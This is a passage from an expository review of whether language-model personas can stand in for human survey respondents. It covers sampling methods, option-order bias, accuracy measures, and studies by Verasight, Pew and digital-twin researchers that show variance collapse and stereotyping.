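Newer models show the fault to different degrees. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Jang and colleagues didn't ask these models survey questions, but Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested two other recent models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on real attitudes. They used 14,000 personas built from participants in the European Social Survey. Repeated answers from the same persona showed only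 12% of the variation that remained among real people after accounting for the traits used in the personas.

### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

Most researchers ask a persona one question, or a small block of questions, and then start a new session. Lam and colleagues call this slow sampling. In fast sampling, the prompt contains the whole questionnaire and the model returns all of one persona's answers at once. Of 75 preprints they reviewed, 66 used slow sampling and 17 used fast sampling, with eight using both. Researchers seldom explain the choice. Slow sampling follows Argyle and colleagues' example, suits older models that handled long prompts badly, and keeps earlier questions from influencing later ones.

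Lam and colleagues compared the two methods by using GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, to simulate 2,012 people from the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. They simulated each person 30 times with each method and compared the answers to 27 questions on immigration and ethics.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Running time for all 60,360 simulations | 335 hours | 50 hours |
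| Cost in model fees | $604 | $302 |
| Average error of the mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with human pattern of associations, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Correlation with human pattern of associations, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The associations in the last two rows measure how strongly answers to one question are related to answers to another. Fast sampling was cheaper and, on these measures, slightly more accurate. Both methods gave the matching real person's exact answer only about 40% of the time, and both showed variance collapse: simulated answers differed from one another much less than human answers did. The two methods erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions. With either method, nearly every synthetic respondent agreed that immigrants fill important job vacancies, while the real Singaporeans were divided.

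The comparison covers one model and one country, and it isn't a clean test of asking questions separately, because the slow method also put all eight immigration questions in a single prompt. Fast sampling has an advantage besides lower cost, because people taking surveys also remember their earlier answers. If a human questionnaire asks about job losses before it asks how people feel about AI, the first question may affect the answer to the second. A fast simulation can reproduce this effect if it keeps the questions in their original order. A slow simulation removes the effect, so its results differ in this respect from the human answers they are compared with.

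### The order and labels of the options

People tend to pick answers near the top of a list, as Mercer's opt-in respondents did. Language models also favour answers by position or label, and their bias can be far stronger. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work in which 43 models favoured the option labelled "A" even after researchers shuffled the answers. It also reports that Brucks and Toubia found GPT-4 chose the same position in the list up to 91.67% of the time. They removed the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

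The AI question has three options and therefore six possible orders. Using each order equally often cancels a preference for a position, but it doesn't produce a meaningful answer if the model responds only to position. A model that always chose the first option would come out at one-third concerned, one-third excited and one-third both, which would look like a divided public. A researcher should therefore report how often the answer changed with the order as well as the average.

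Ahnert and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on the layout of the options. They showed the options in original and reversed order, with and without letters or other labels, and scored the agreement between the four versions on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model had to write a valid option. For the smallest, no method scored above 0.34. A result that depends on the layout of the list is hard to defend as public opinion, so these scores are a strong argument against using either small models or first-token probabilities.

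Other errors are hard to predict from experience with human surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a study by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models mostly did not share human response biases. It also describes a study by Braun in which models answering in English leaned towards "no", whereas people tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. The direction of the bias varies between models, so answers to a yes-or-no question about banning an AI system could be skewed towards "yes" with one model and towards "no" with another.

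Jang and colleagues used this sensitivity to vary the model's answers. From call to call, they changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, so that a model that would otherwise repeat one answer would sometimes give another. With GPT-4o, this reduced the distance from the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Changing only spaces and punctuation barely reduced it.

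Reordering the options added variation that was partly meaningful, since the differences between Democratic and Republican personas also came closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Some of the improvement might still be noise, because any added variety might improve on a model that keeps repeating itself. Jang and colleagues leave open why reordering has this effect. The method is useful for getting an answer from each persona, for example to tabulate views on AI by party. For overall percentages alone, asking the model for them directly was still much more accurate.

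### Richer personas and fine-tuned models

A basic persona may not improve the answers at all. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on 31 World Values Survey questions, with and without eight facts about a real American respondent. Llama-2-13B matched that person's answer 36.6% of the time with the persona and 37.0% without it. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.8% of the time with the persona and 39.1% without it. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. Both models are weak, and the personas left out party and ideology. Including those might have helped, though probably less with opinions about AI than with votes.

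Giving each persona a backstory can give two people with the same age, job and party a reason to disagree. One might have a son who lost his call-centre job to a chatbot, and the other a daughter who builds chatbots. The researcher can write the persona's traits as a first-person introduction or have a model invent a life story to fit them. In a method called Anthology, a model instead writes life stories freely, and the researcher then matches them to survey participants with similar traits.

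Bang and colleagues compared these methods on an American survey with 14 policy questions. They measured how far the correlations between simulated answers were from those between human answers, so lower scores are better. Two human samples differed by 1.10. With Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, basic personas scored 1.65, first-person backstories 1.51, invented life stories 1.46 and Anthology 1.87. The improvements from first-person backstories and life stories are misleading. Both made a persona less likely to give the same answer twice, with consistency at 33% and 43% of the human level, against 52% for basic personas. Random answers weaken every correlation, which lowers the score because the correlations between simulated answers are too strong to begin with.

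This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who found too little variation between repeated calls. Part of the difference comes from the models, since Gemma, another open model, mostly changed its answers less often than people do in Bang and colleagues' tests. The two teams also apply different standards. Jang and colleagues want repeated calls to vary as the thousands of people who fit the same six-trait description do. Bang and colleagues treat each persona as one person, who should mostly give the same answer when asked again. Meeting the first standard is enough for a topline, but the second matters if a ministry simulates the same panel before and after an announcement about AI, because random switching would look like people changing their minds.

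They solve this by varying the descriptions. Each latent-predisposition persona has a level of interest in politics and rates each of six broad values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important. Unless its interest in politics is high, it also disagrees with its own party on some issues, and it does so more often the lower its interest. The researchers draw these details at random, without using any real person's answers.

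They then make each persona more consistent by raising its answer probabilities to the power 1/0.15 and rescaling them to add up to 1. This would turn probabilities of 55%, 10% and 35% into about 95%, 0% and 5%. They intend this near-certainty, which ruined the earlier sample, but here two women from Ohio can answer differently because their descriptions differ. Finally, they adjust the answers to match published overall results from human surveys, or results by party.

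Compared at 90% of human consistency, the new personas had an error of 1.65 on the survey with 14 policy questions, against 2.15 for the best alternative. They also had the lowest error in the other five combinations of model and survey. With GPT-6.1-Sol, a commercial model with hidden probabilities, the new personas had a lower error than basic ones when the researchers adjusted only to toplines (2.47 against 3.91), but a higher error when they adjusted to results by party (2.22 against 1.91).

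The method has two drawbacks for research on AI. The adjustment needs human results for the question, so it cannot predict the overall result for a question that has not been polled. The prompts also describe departures from the party line as "more liberal" or "more conservative", and it is unclear which label fits a wish to slow down AI. Bang and colleagues tested the method only on American political surveys, where party is the main dividing line.

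Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on real survey answers. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe two uses. Kim and Lee trained models on surveys repeated over many years to fill in answers for years when a question wasn't asked. Cao and colleagues trained models on national results from international surveys, which brought the predicted percentages closer to the real ones, even for questions and countries left out of the training. Correlations between answers may be harder to reproduce. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which neither personas nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations found in the World Values Survey.

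Fine-tuning also requires human answers, and so do digital twins, which are synthetic respondents built from extensive data on one real person. For opinions about AI, those answers have to be recent, because the differences between liberals and conservatives have changed a lot since 2023.

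## How well synthetic samples match human surveys

Simile's claim of 85 to 99% accuracy could mean several things. A synthetic sample can match a poll's overall percentages but get many individuals' answers wrong. It can also rank people correctly from least to most worried about AI but underestimate how worried they all are. Researchers therefore use several measures of accuracy.

### Measures of agreement

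In December 2025 Verasight, an American survey company, asked 1,000 adults how often in the last six months it had been easy to get the health care they needed. It then had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answer as those people. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* gives both results.

| Answer | People | Synthetic respondents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 43% | 0% | 43 points |
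| Usually | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Sometimes | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| Never | 7% | 0% | 7 points |

The most common measure is the mean absolute error. If a share *p*ⱼ of people and a share *q*ⱼ of synthetic respondents choose option *j*, and there are *k* options, it is

MAE = (1/*k*) Σ |*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ|.

The mean absolute difference across the four answer options is (43 + 5 + 45 + 7)/4 = 25 points. The total variation distance is 50%, so half of the synthetic answers would have to change to match the human result.

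The mean absolute error depends on how many options a question has. The differences across all options add up to at most 200 points, so the error can reach 100 points on a yes-or-no question but only 40 on a question with five options. Options that nobody chooses also lower the error. In the same survey, a question about unplugging from digital devices had an error of 14 points over its seven options. Without "other" and "I would rather not say", which almost nobody chose, the error is nearly 20.

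Neither measure takes account of the order of the options. Suppose a simulation wrongly moves 20% of the sample from "always" to "usually", and another moves the same 20% from "always" to "never". Both have a mean absolute error of 10 points, though the second is a worse mistake. The Wasserstein distance captures the difference. It adds up the gaps between the cumulative shares,

*W* = Σ |*F*(*j*) − *G*(*j*)|, for *j* from 1 to *k* − 1,

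where *F*(*j*) is the share of people who chose option *j* or an earlier one, and *G*(*j*) is the same share among synthetic respondents. For the two invented simulations, *W* is 0.2 and 0.6. For the real health care question it is 0.43 + 0.38 + 0.07 = 0.88, so the average answer is nearly one full step out of place.

All of these measures compare percentages. If each persona copies a real person, a researcher can also count how often the two give the same answer (individual accuracy), or calculate the correlation between their answers across the sample. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a licence for powerful AI models, and three simulations try to reproduce their answers:

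| Simulation | Topline error | Individual accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for everyone | 40 points | 60% | cannot be calculated |
| "Yes" for 60 people picked at random | 0 points | 52% on average | 0 on average |
| "Yes" for 50 of the 60 supporters and no opponents | 10 points | 90% | 0.82 |

The second simulation matches the topline exactly but contains no information about who wants a licence. The third gets most people's answers right but misses the topline by 10 points. Correlation can also mislead, because it ignores errors that all the personas share. If every persona rated AI two points too high on a ten-point scale, the correlation would still be 1.

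The last measure compares how answers to different questions are related. A researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of questions among people, does the same among synthetic respondents, and averages the gaps. For example, half of a population might trust AI companies and the other half might want to ban AI smarter than humans, with nobody doing both. A simulation that gave each persona its two answers independently would get the overall percentages right, but a quarter of its sample would both trust the companies and want the ban.

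A score on any of these measures needs a naive baseline, a prediction that requires no knowledge of the subject. Giving each of the four health care answers 25% would have produced a mean absolute error of 14 points, compared with 25 for GPT-5.2. One way to express the comparison is a skill score,

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the baseline),

which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that only equals the baseline. GPT-5.2 scores −0.79 on this question. For individual accuracy, a natural baseline is to give everyone the most common answer. In the licence example this gets 60% right, which beats the simulation with the perfect topline.

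### Pew's test and the problem of groups

Pew Research Center published its own experiment, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026), on 30 September 2026. It reports that polls of digital twins gave poor estimates of the public mood and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. According to the chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, and nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. Such false near-unanimity would be easy to miss in polls about AI, where large majorities are common.

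Pew Research Center conducts polls of real people and considers them essential to measuring opinion, so it has a stake in how synthetic samples perform. Its result is still informative because a digital twin contains more information about a person than the usual handful of traits. The difficulty in simulating Republicans' views also fits other studies, which Pew summarises as finding that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree.

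*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) used personas to compare three leading models' answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered seven areas, including technology use, politics and employment. For particular groups, the models' answers were less accurate than the survey's overall average answer.

Verasight's health care question shows how a model can do worse than such a simple rule. The table gives the share of each income group that answered "always" or "usually".

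| Household income | People | Synthetic respondents | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 73% | 0% | 78% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 77% | 35% | 78% |
| $100,000–$149,999 | 85% | 88% | 78% |
| Over $150,000 | 84% | 96% | 78% |

GPT-5.2 correctly predicted that access is easier for people with more money, but it put the gap between the top and bottom groups at 96 points, when the survey gap was 11. Its average error across the four groups was 32.5 points. Using the survey average as the estimate for every group would have given an average error of less than 5 points.

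Finding the survey average requires a survey, so Ratto's comparison applies to a researcher who already has overall results from people and wants to simulate the results for each group. On these surveys, the simulated group results would have been less accurate than using the survey average for every group. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The method would therefore be least reliable for uses such as a ministry trying to learn how unemployed people feel about automation.

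### Verasight's experiments

Verasight has published a series of such tests. The company sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic ones worked, which is a reason for some caution about its conclusions. But it publishes its prompts and question wordings, and its reports include results that favour synthetic samples.

*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes the company's first experiment, which turned 1,500 respondents into personas and put three questions to GPT-4o-mini. The model's estimate of President Trump's approval was off by about four points. On a question about relaxing zoning rules to build more homes, the model put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. Errors reached 30 points in small subgroups. In a second study, the company added voting records, each person's opinion on tariffs,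 step-by-step reasoning and a newer model. Each addition improved some estimates and worsened others.

For its December 2025 survey, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, on topics including politics, health care and education. It put the questions to 2,000 adults and to a language model playing a persona of each adult. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, compared the percentages of adults and personas choosing each of the 305 answer options to 52 questions, and found a mean absolute error of 14.5 points. The error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care.

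The error averaged 14.5 points per option, and the questions had nearly six options on average, so about 43% of the synthetic answers to a typical question would have to change to match the human ones. A seller could still advertise this result as 85.5% accurate by subtracting the error from 100.

The model did worst on questions that let people tick several answers. It never chose 24 of the 77 options in these questions, including one that 40% of people selected. Morris and Leff left these questions out of the average and advise against simulating them. A question that asks people to tick which AI tools they have tried would be of this type.

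Morris and Leff also found that the simulated shares rose by only 0.82 points for each one-point rise in the human shares. They conclude that the model spreads its answers evenly when it is uncertain. A model that is nearly certain but often picks the wrong option would also produce a slope below 1, and their data suggest this happened on at least some questions. All the synthetic respondents called a university degree "somewhat important" in today's job market, but only 43% of people did. On the health care question, no synthetic respondents chose "always", the most popular human answer.

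### A stronger simulation

In its next study, Verasight tried to give the method its best chance. Morris and colleagues built a system called THESEUS in five steps:

1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census records, with their real combinations of age, sex, race, education, income and place.
2. They added facts about each person's area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. They used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits.
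4. GPT-5.4 gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions, after reasoning through the person's profile.
5. They weighted the results to match the population and compared them with answers from the real interviews.

The mean absolute error was 6.6 points. Accuracy varied greatly between questions. The published errors understate this variation because the hardest questions tended to have more options. The last column below corrects for this by giving the share of synthetic answers that would have to change to match the human survey, which is half the error multiplied by the number of options.

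| Question | Options | Mean absolute error | Answers to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Willingness to vote for a new party | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

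To judge the best results, Morris and colleagues estimated how much a real poll would differ from the full set of interviews by chance alone. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people from those interviews and measured each sample's error. In theory, the average error is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 1.3 points for 1,000 people who split evenly. THESEUS was close to this level of error on the vote for Congress and on Trump approval. These are among the questions pollsters ask most often, so a client could have found the answers in published polls.

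Verasight puts the cost of THESEUS's 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 that 18 to 35% of people say "don't know" to unfamiliar policy questions, such as DC statehood. The model's realism in simulating people without an opinion therefore came partly from their prompt.

Most attempts to improve the system failed. Raising the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude left the error essentially unchanged, so the two models probably make similar mistakes. When the researchers added current news to the prompt, the synthetic respondents followed the national picture as if it were an instruction and became more alike.

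Step-by-step reasoning lowered the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although Ahnert and colleagues had found no consistent benefit. The difference may be due to the prompts. Verasight's prompts instructed the model to begin with party and ideology, which strongly predict answers to many of these 16 questions. In a variant, the researchers asked the model for a national forecast and moved every persona's probabilities halfway towards it. This helped most with questions about recent events, but it made the silicon sample partly a forecast.

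Errors were larger within partisan groups, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The system's estimates for both parties were too close to an even split, the opposite of the exaggeration Pew found. Morris and colleagues call it paradoxical that the system did not underestimate agreement among other fairly uniform groups, such as Black voters.

The way the personas were built is a likely reason for the error. Separate models predicted each persona's party and past vote, which would create too many Democrats who voted for Trump and too many Republicans who did not. Race came directly from census records, so it had no prediction error. If this is right, some of the error comes from the sample of personas and would remain even with a perfect language model.

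### A test on results that did not exist yet

In all of these experiments, the model might have seen relevant polls during training. Verasight's newest study, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, avoids that problem by predicting an election. For 14 competitive races, the company drew 1,000 personas per state and had GPT-6-sol, an advanced OpenAI model, estimate how each would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote and later compared them with the preliminary returns and with polling averages from the same day as the forecasts.

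| | Synthetic samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. Its square equals the squared average lean plus the variance of the errors around that lean. Without the lean, the typical error is about 6.0 points for the synthetic samples and 5.1 for the polls. The remaining gap is small, and much of the polls' advantage came from a weaker Republican lean that year.

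Polls picked only one more winner than the simulation across 14 races, so the comparison doesn't prove that polls will always do better. But the simulation did worse even though voting is about the easiest subject to simulate and Verasight had first adjusted its mix of personas to match the 2024 election result. The synthetic respondents got the direction of most divides between groups right, and these divides had a correlation of 0.79 with those in a large voter poll, but they were too small. The synthetic respondents were least accurate for young people, people who had not voted in 2024 and independents, a group GPT-3 had also simulated poorly.

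### Matching percentages without matching people

Some companies market their synthetic respondents as stand-ins for particular customers or voters, which requires accuracy about individuals as well as totals. A nearly correct total can still include many individual errors, as Verasight's first experiment shows. The model's estimate of Trump approval was off by about four points, yet it labeled roughly 20% of the people who disapproved as approving. If about half the sample disapproved, those errors alone would have raised approval by about 10 points, so errors in the other direction must have cancelled most of that increase.

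In the 19 studies described in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the average correlation between a digital twin's answers and those of the real person was only 0.20.

A company that shows its simulation gives stable results has not shown that they are accurate, because the simulation may repeat the same errors each time. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 123 variables, and collected 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini alongside three human samples. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing people's.

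Synthetic survey results may change when a company updates its model. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) reports that the same prompt produced different results over three months.

Relationships between answers are harder to reproduce than the overall results for each question, because the number of question pairs grows quickly as a survey gets longer. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, on 52 questions about attitudes, which form 1,326 pairs. It used polychoric correlations, which suit answers on short ordered scales such as "agree" to "disagree".

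One of their measures is the share of all variation in the answers that falls along a single line, such as the line from left to right. If every pair of *k* questions has the same correlation *r*, that share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

If every pair of 52 questions has the same correlation *r*, a single dimension explains 12% of the variance in answers when *r* is 0.1 and 51% when *r* is 0.5. In the second case, a researcher can infer a good deal about each answer from a person's position on that dimension. The simulated personas in Bang and colleagues' tests usually held more consistent opinions than real people do.

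In Argyle and colleagues' third study, GPT-3 came close to reproducing the associations between people's survey answers, but each prompt already contained most of a person's real answers, and therefore much of the pattern being measured. When a persona lists only demographic traits, the model has to generate that whole pattern itself.

For research on AI policy, the relationships between attitudes may matter more than the totals. A campaign might use a synthetic sample to test whether greater trust in AI companies would weaken support for a ban, as Bullock and colleagues' results suggest it could. If the model overstates that link, the campaign will overestimate how many supporters it would lose, even if the sample matches the public's overall levels of trust and support for the ban.

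### What predicts success, and which AI questions qualify

Morris and Leff say that for a simulation to work well, the model must have learned how different groups think about the subject, and opinion must divide predictably between those groups. Their most accurate results fit this description, with errors of 2.5 points on restricting Black Lives Matter protests, 3.4 on whether capitalism works for the average American and 3.8 on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Pollsters had presumably rarely or never asked about the park, so a simulation can be accurate without past polling on a question when party almost entirely determines the answer.

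The largest errors were on questions about personal experience and on opinions that vary within every group. The error was 33 points on whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones, 30 on experiences of inadequate medical care and 27 on trends in customer service. Questions about recent events are sometimes difficult too. THESEUS was off by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the strike on Venezuela but by only 4.6 on whether military operations in Iran were a good use of public money. Party strongly predicts people's views on the Iran question but only weakly predicts who has been following the news.

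By these standards, few AI questions look easy. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether people are more concerned or excited about AI, so a model may well have learned the usual result. But party doesn't help predict individual answers. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party in earlier years, so a model that applied the old pattern would produce a partisan gap that no longer exists. A model could get the topline right by recalling past polls, so a correct topline on this question would be weak evidence that the personas are good.

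Questions about the pace of AI and the seriousness of its risks are somewhat more promising. The parties differ enough on both for party affiliation to help the model predict answers, though far less than they do on votes. Questions about a person's own use of AI, or how much they have read about it, resemble the health care and Venezuela questions and will probably produce large errors.

The ministry's question about licensing powerful models meets neither condition, because few voters have heard their party take a position on it and it involves a trade-off between safety and innovation. The closest comparisons in Verasight's data are probably DC statehood and the choice between taxes, spending and the deficit, where the errors were 8.8 and 11.0 points. A 9-point error in the wrong direction would turn the modest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment into a majority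 for innovation.

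## Too little disagreement and exaggerated group differences

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes two faults, near-unanimous answers and exaggerated differences between groups. A model can have both faults because it can understate the range of opinion within each group while exaggerating the differences between groups.

Suppose people rate their support for licensing powerful AI models from 1 to 7. A person's answer is then

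*m* + *g* + *u*,

where *m* is the population's average, *g* is how far the person's party sits from that average, and *u* is whatever sets the person apart from others in the same party. If *g* and *u* are unrelated, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to the variance of all the answers. A simulated answer is

*d* + *a*·*g* + *b*·*u*,

where *d* is the model's default answer. If *a* is above 1, the model exaggerates the gap between the parties. If *b* is close to 0, people in the same party all sound alike. Stereotyping means that simulated answers follow a group label more closely than the group's real members do, and it occurs whenever *a* is larger than *b*. The table shows an invented case with two parties of equal size, in which *a* is 3 and *b* is one-third.

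| | People | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties' averages | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the whole sample | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| Share of the variance that party explains | 2% | 59% |

The gap between the parties is three times as large in the synthetic sample as in the real one, but the overall spread of the synthetic responses is only half as large.

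A persona made of demographic traits gives the model no information about *u*. Chatbots also tend to repeat their most likely answer to a given prompt, so randomness in their answers does not replace the missing variation in *u*. Any differences between personas' answers must then come from their demographic labels.

The size of *a* is hard to predict. It was below 1 for the parties in THESEUS, the system that gave Morris and colleagues estimates too close to an even split. Ratto found that models compressed group differences on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most. The models erased the differences between groups on some questions about access to services, but on Verasight's question about getting health care, GPT-5.2 made the gap between the richest and poorest households nearly nine times too large. Different models sometimes misrepresented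 the same group in different ways on the same question, so researchers can't correct the problem by shrinking every gap by a fixed amount.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

If the problem is missing information about *u*, adding that information should help. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using an existing panel of over 2,000 Americans. Each had spent nearly two and a half hours over four sessions answering more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographic traits. The researchers put each person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

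They then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance, and asked the people and their twins the same questions. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 members of the panel took part, most in several studies. The subjects included politics, privacy, luxury goods, sharing news, applying for jobs and some uses of technology.

They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

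| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, the twins' predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a model given no information about the person. The 500 answers gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic traits.

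Full twins did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference between correlation and accuracy with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. Full twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show who feels less in control. The improved correlation was still only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for about 4% of the variation among people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

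Pollsters care more about averages than about individual answers. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The authors calculated that asking about ten people at random would estimate the human average about as well.

The researchers tried several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's answers. The highest correlation in any of these trials was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0. Part of the limit seems to come from the background data. The team also trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers plus other people's responses to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 such responses. The twins' correlation was about the same as the statistical model's after training on 180 people, a respectable result given that the twins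 had seen no answers to the new questions. Their accuracy only matched that of a model trained on about 75 people.

### Closer to the default than to the person

The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues call this insufficient individuation, meaning that the personal data move the model away from its default answer, but not far enough. They measured it as the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the full twins' answers and each of three other sets of answers.

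| The full twin compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| A persona with only demographic traits | 0.132 |
| The same model with no persona | 0.175 |
| The real person | 0.252 |

The twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented, and closest to those of personas with the same 14 demographic traits. The paper interprets the twins' similarity to these personas as evidence of stereotyping.

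The comparison probably overstates the problem. People don't answer the same question identically every time, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from its human's, and a fairer test would account for this. A full twin and a demographic persona also come from the same model and share its errors, which makes their answers more similar even without stereotyping. The registered plan covered the accuracy scores but not the analysis of distortions, which was exploratory.

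The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The paper calls this representation bias, and it persisted even with 500 answers per person. Ratto also found that models do worse for disadvantaged groups.

Another distortion is hyper-rationality. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce some familiar quirks of choice. For example, adding a clearly inferior product to a shelf makes people more likely to buy the better product it resembles, but it did not have this effect on the twins. In one new experiment, the twins did not favour a preselected option, yet they strongly favoured one in a version of a famous published experiment, which the model had probably read about. The paper also lists several leanings in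 the twins' opinions, some of them favourable to technology.

### What interviews add

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that better information can reduce these faults. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games for real money and five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

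The team first used GPT-4o and later repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. Claude had to predict each person's exact answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
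| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Earlier digital-twin studies divided their accuracy by people's own consistency. Here, that would give the combined interview and survey method a score of 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the accuracy of that simple prediction and people's own consistency each method closes. Demographic traits close about 5% of the gap, and the interview and survey together close about two-thirds.

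Richer information also made the whole sample more realistic. The table below shows the average strength of the correlations, whether positive or negative.

| Measure | Demographic traits | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation that falls along a single line | 43% | 24% | 14% |
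| Correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

With demographic personas, ideology was more than twice as strongly linked to attitudes as it was among real people. Using interviews and survey answers reduced that gap by 60%. Estimates of experimental effects also improved but were still nearly five times too large. One reason is that researchers usually divide the difference between two experimental groups by the standard deviation, so too little variation in the answers inflates the result. If the standard deviation is half what it should be, an effect looks twice as large even when the difference is right. A campaign that tested a promise about AI on such a sample would probably overestimate how many people the promise would persuade.

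Park and colleagues also repeated the test of individuation and allowed for people's inconsistency. Demographic personas matched the answer of a model with no persona 75% of the time, but the real person's answer only 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the no-persona answer 64% of the time and the real person's answer 73% of the time. People repeated their own earlier answers 80% of the time. The richer simulations also matched the person 3.6 points more often than they matched a prediction from demographic traits. The gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 points.

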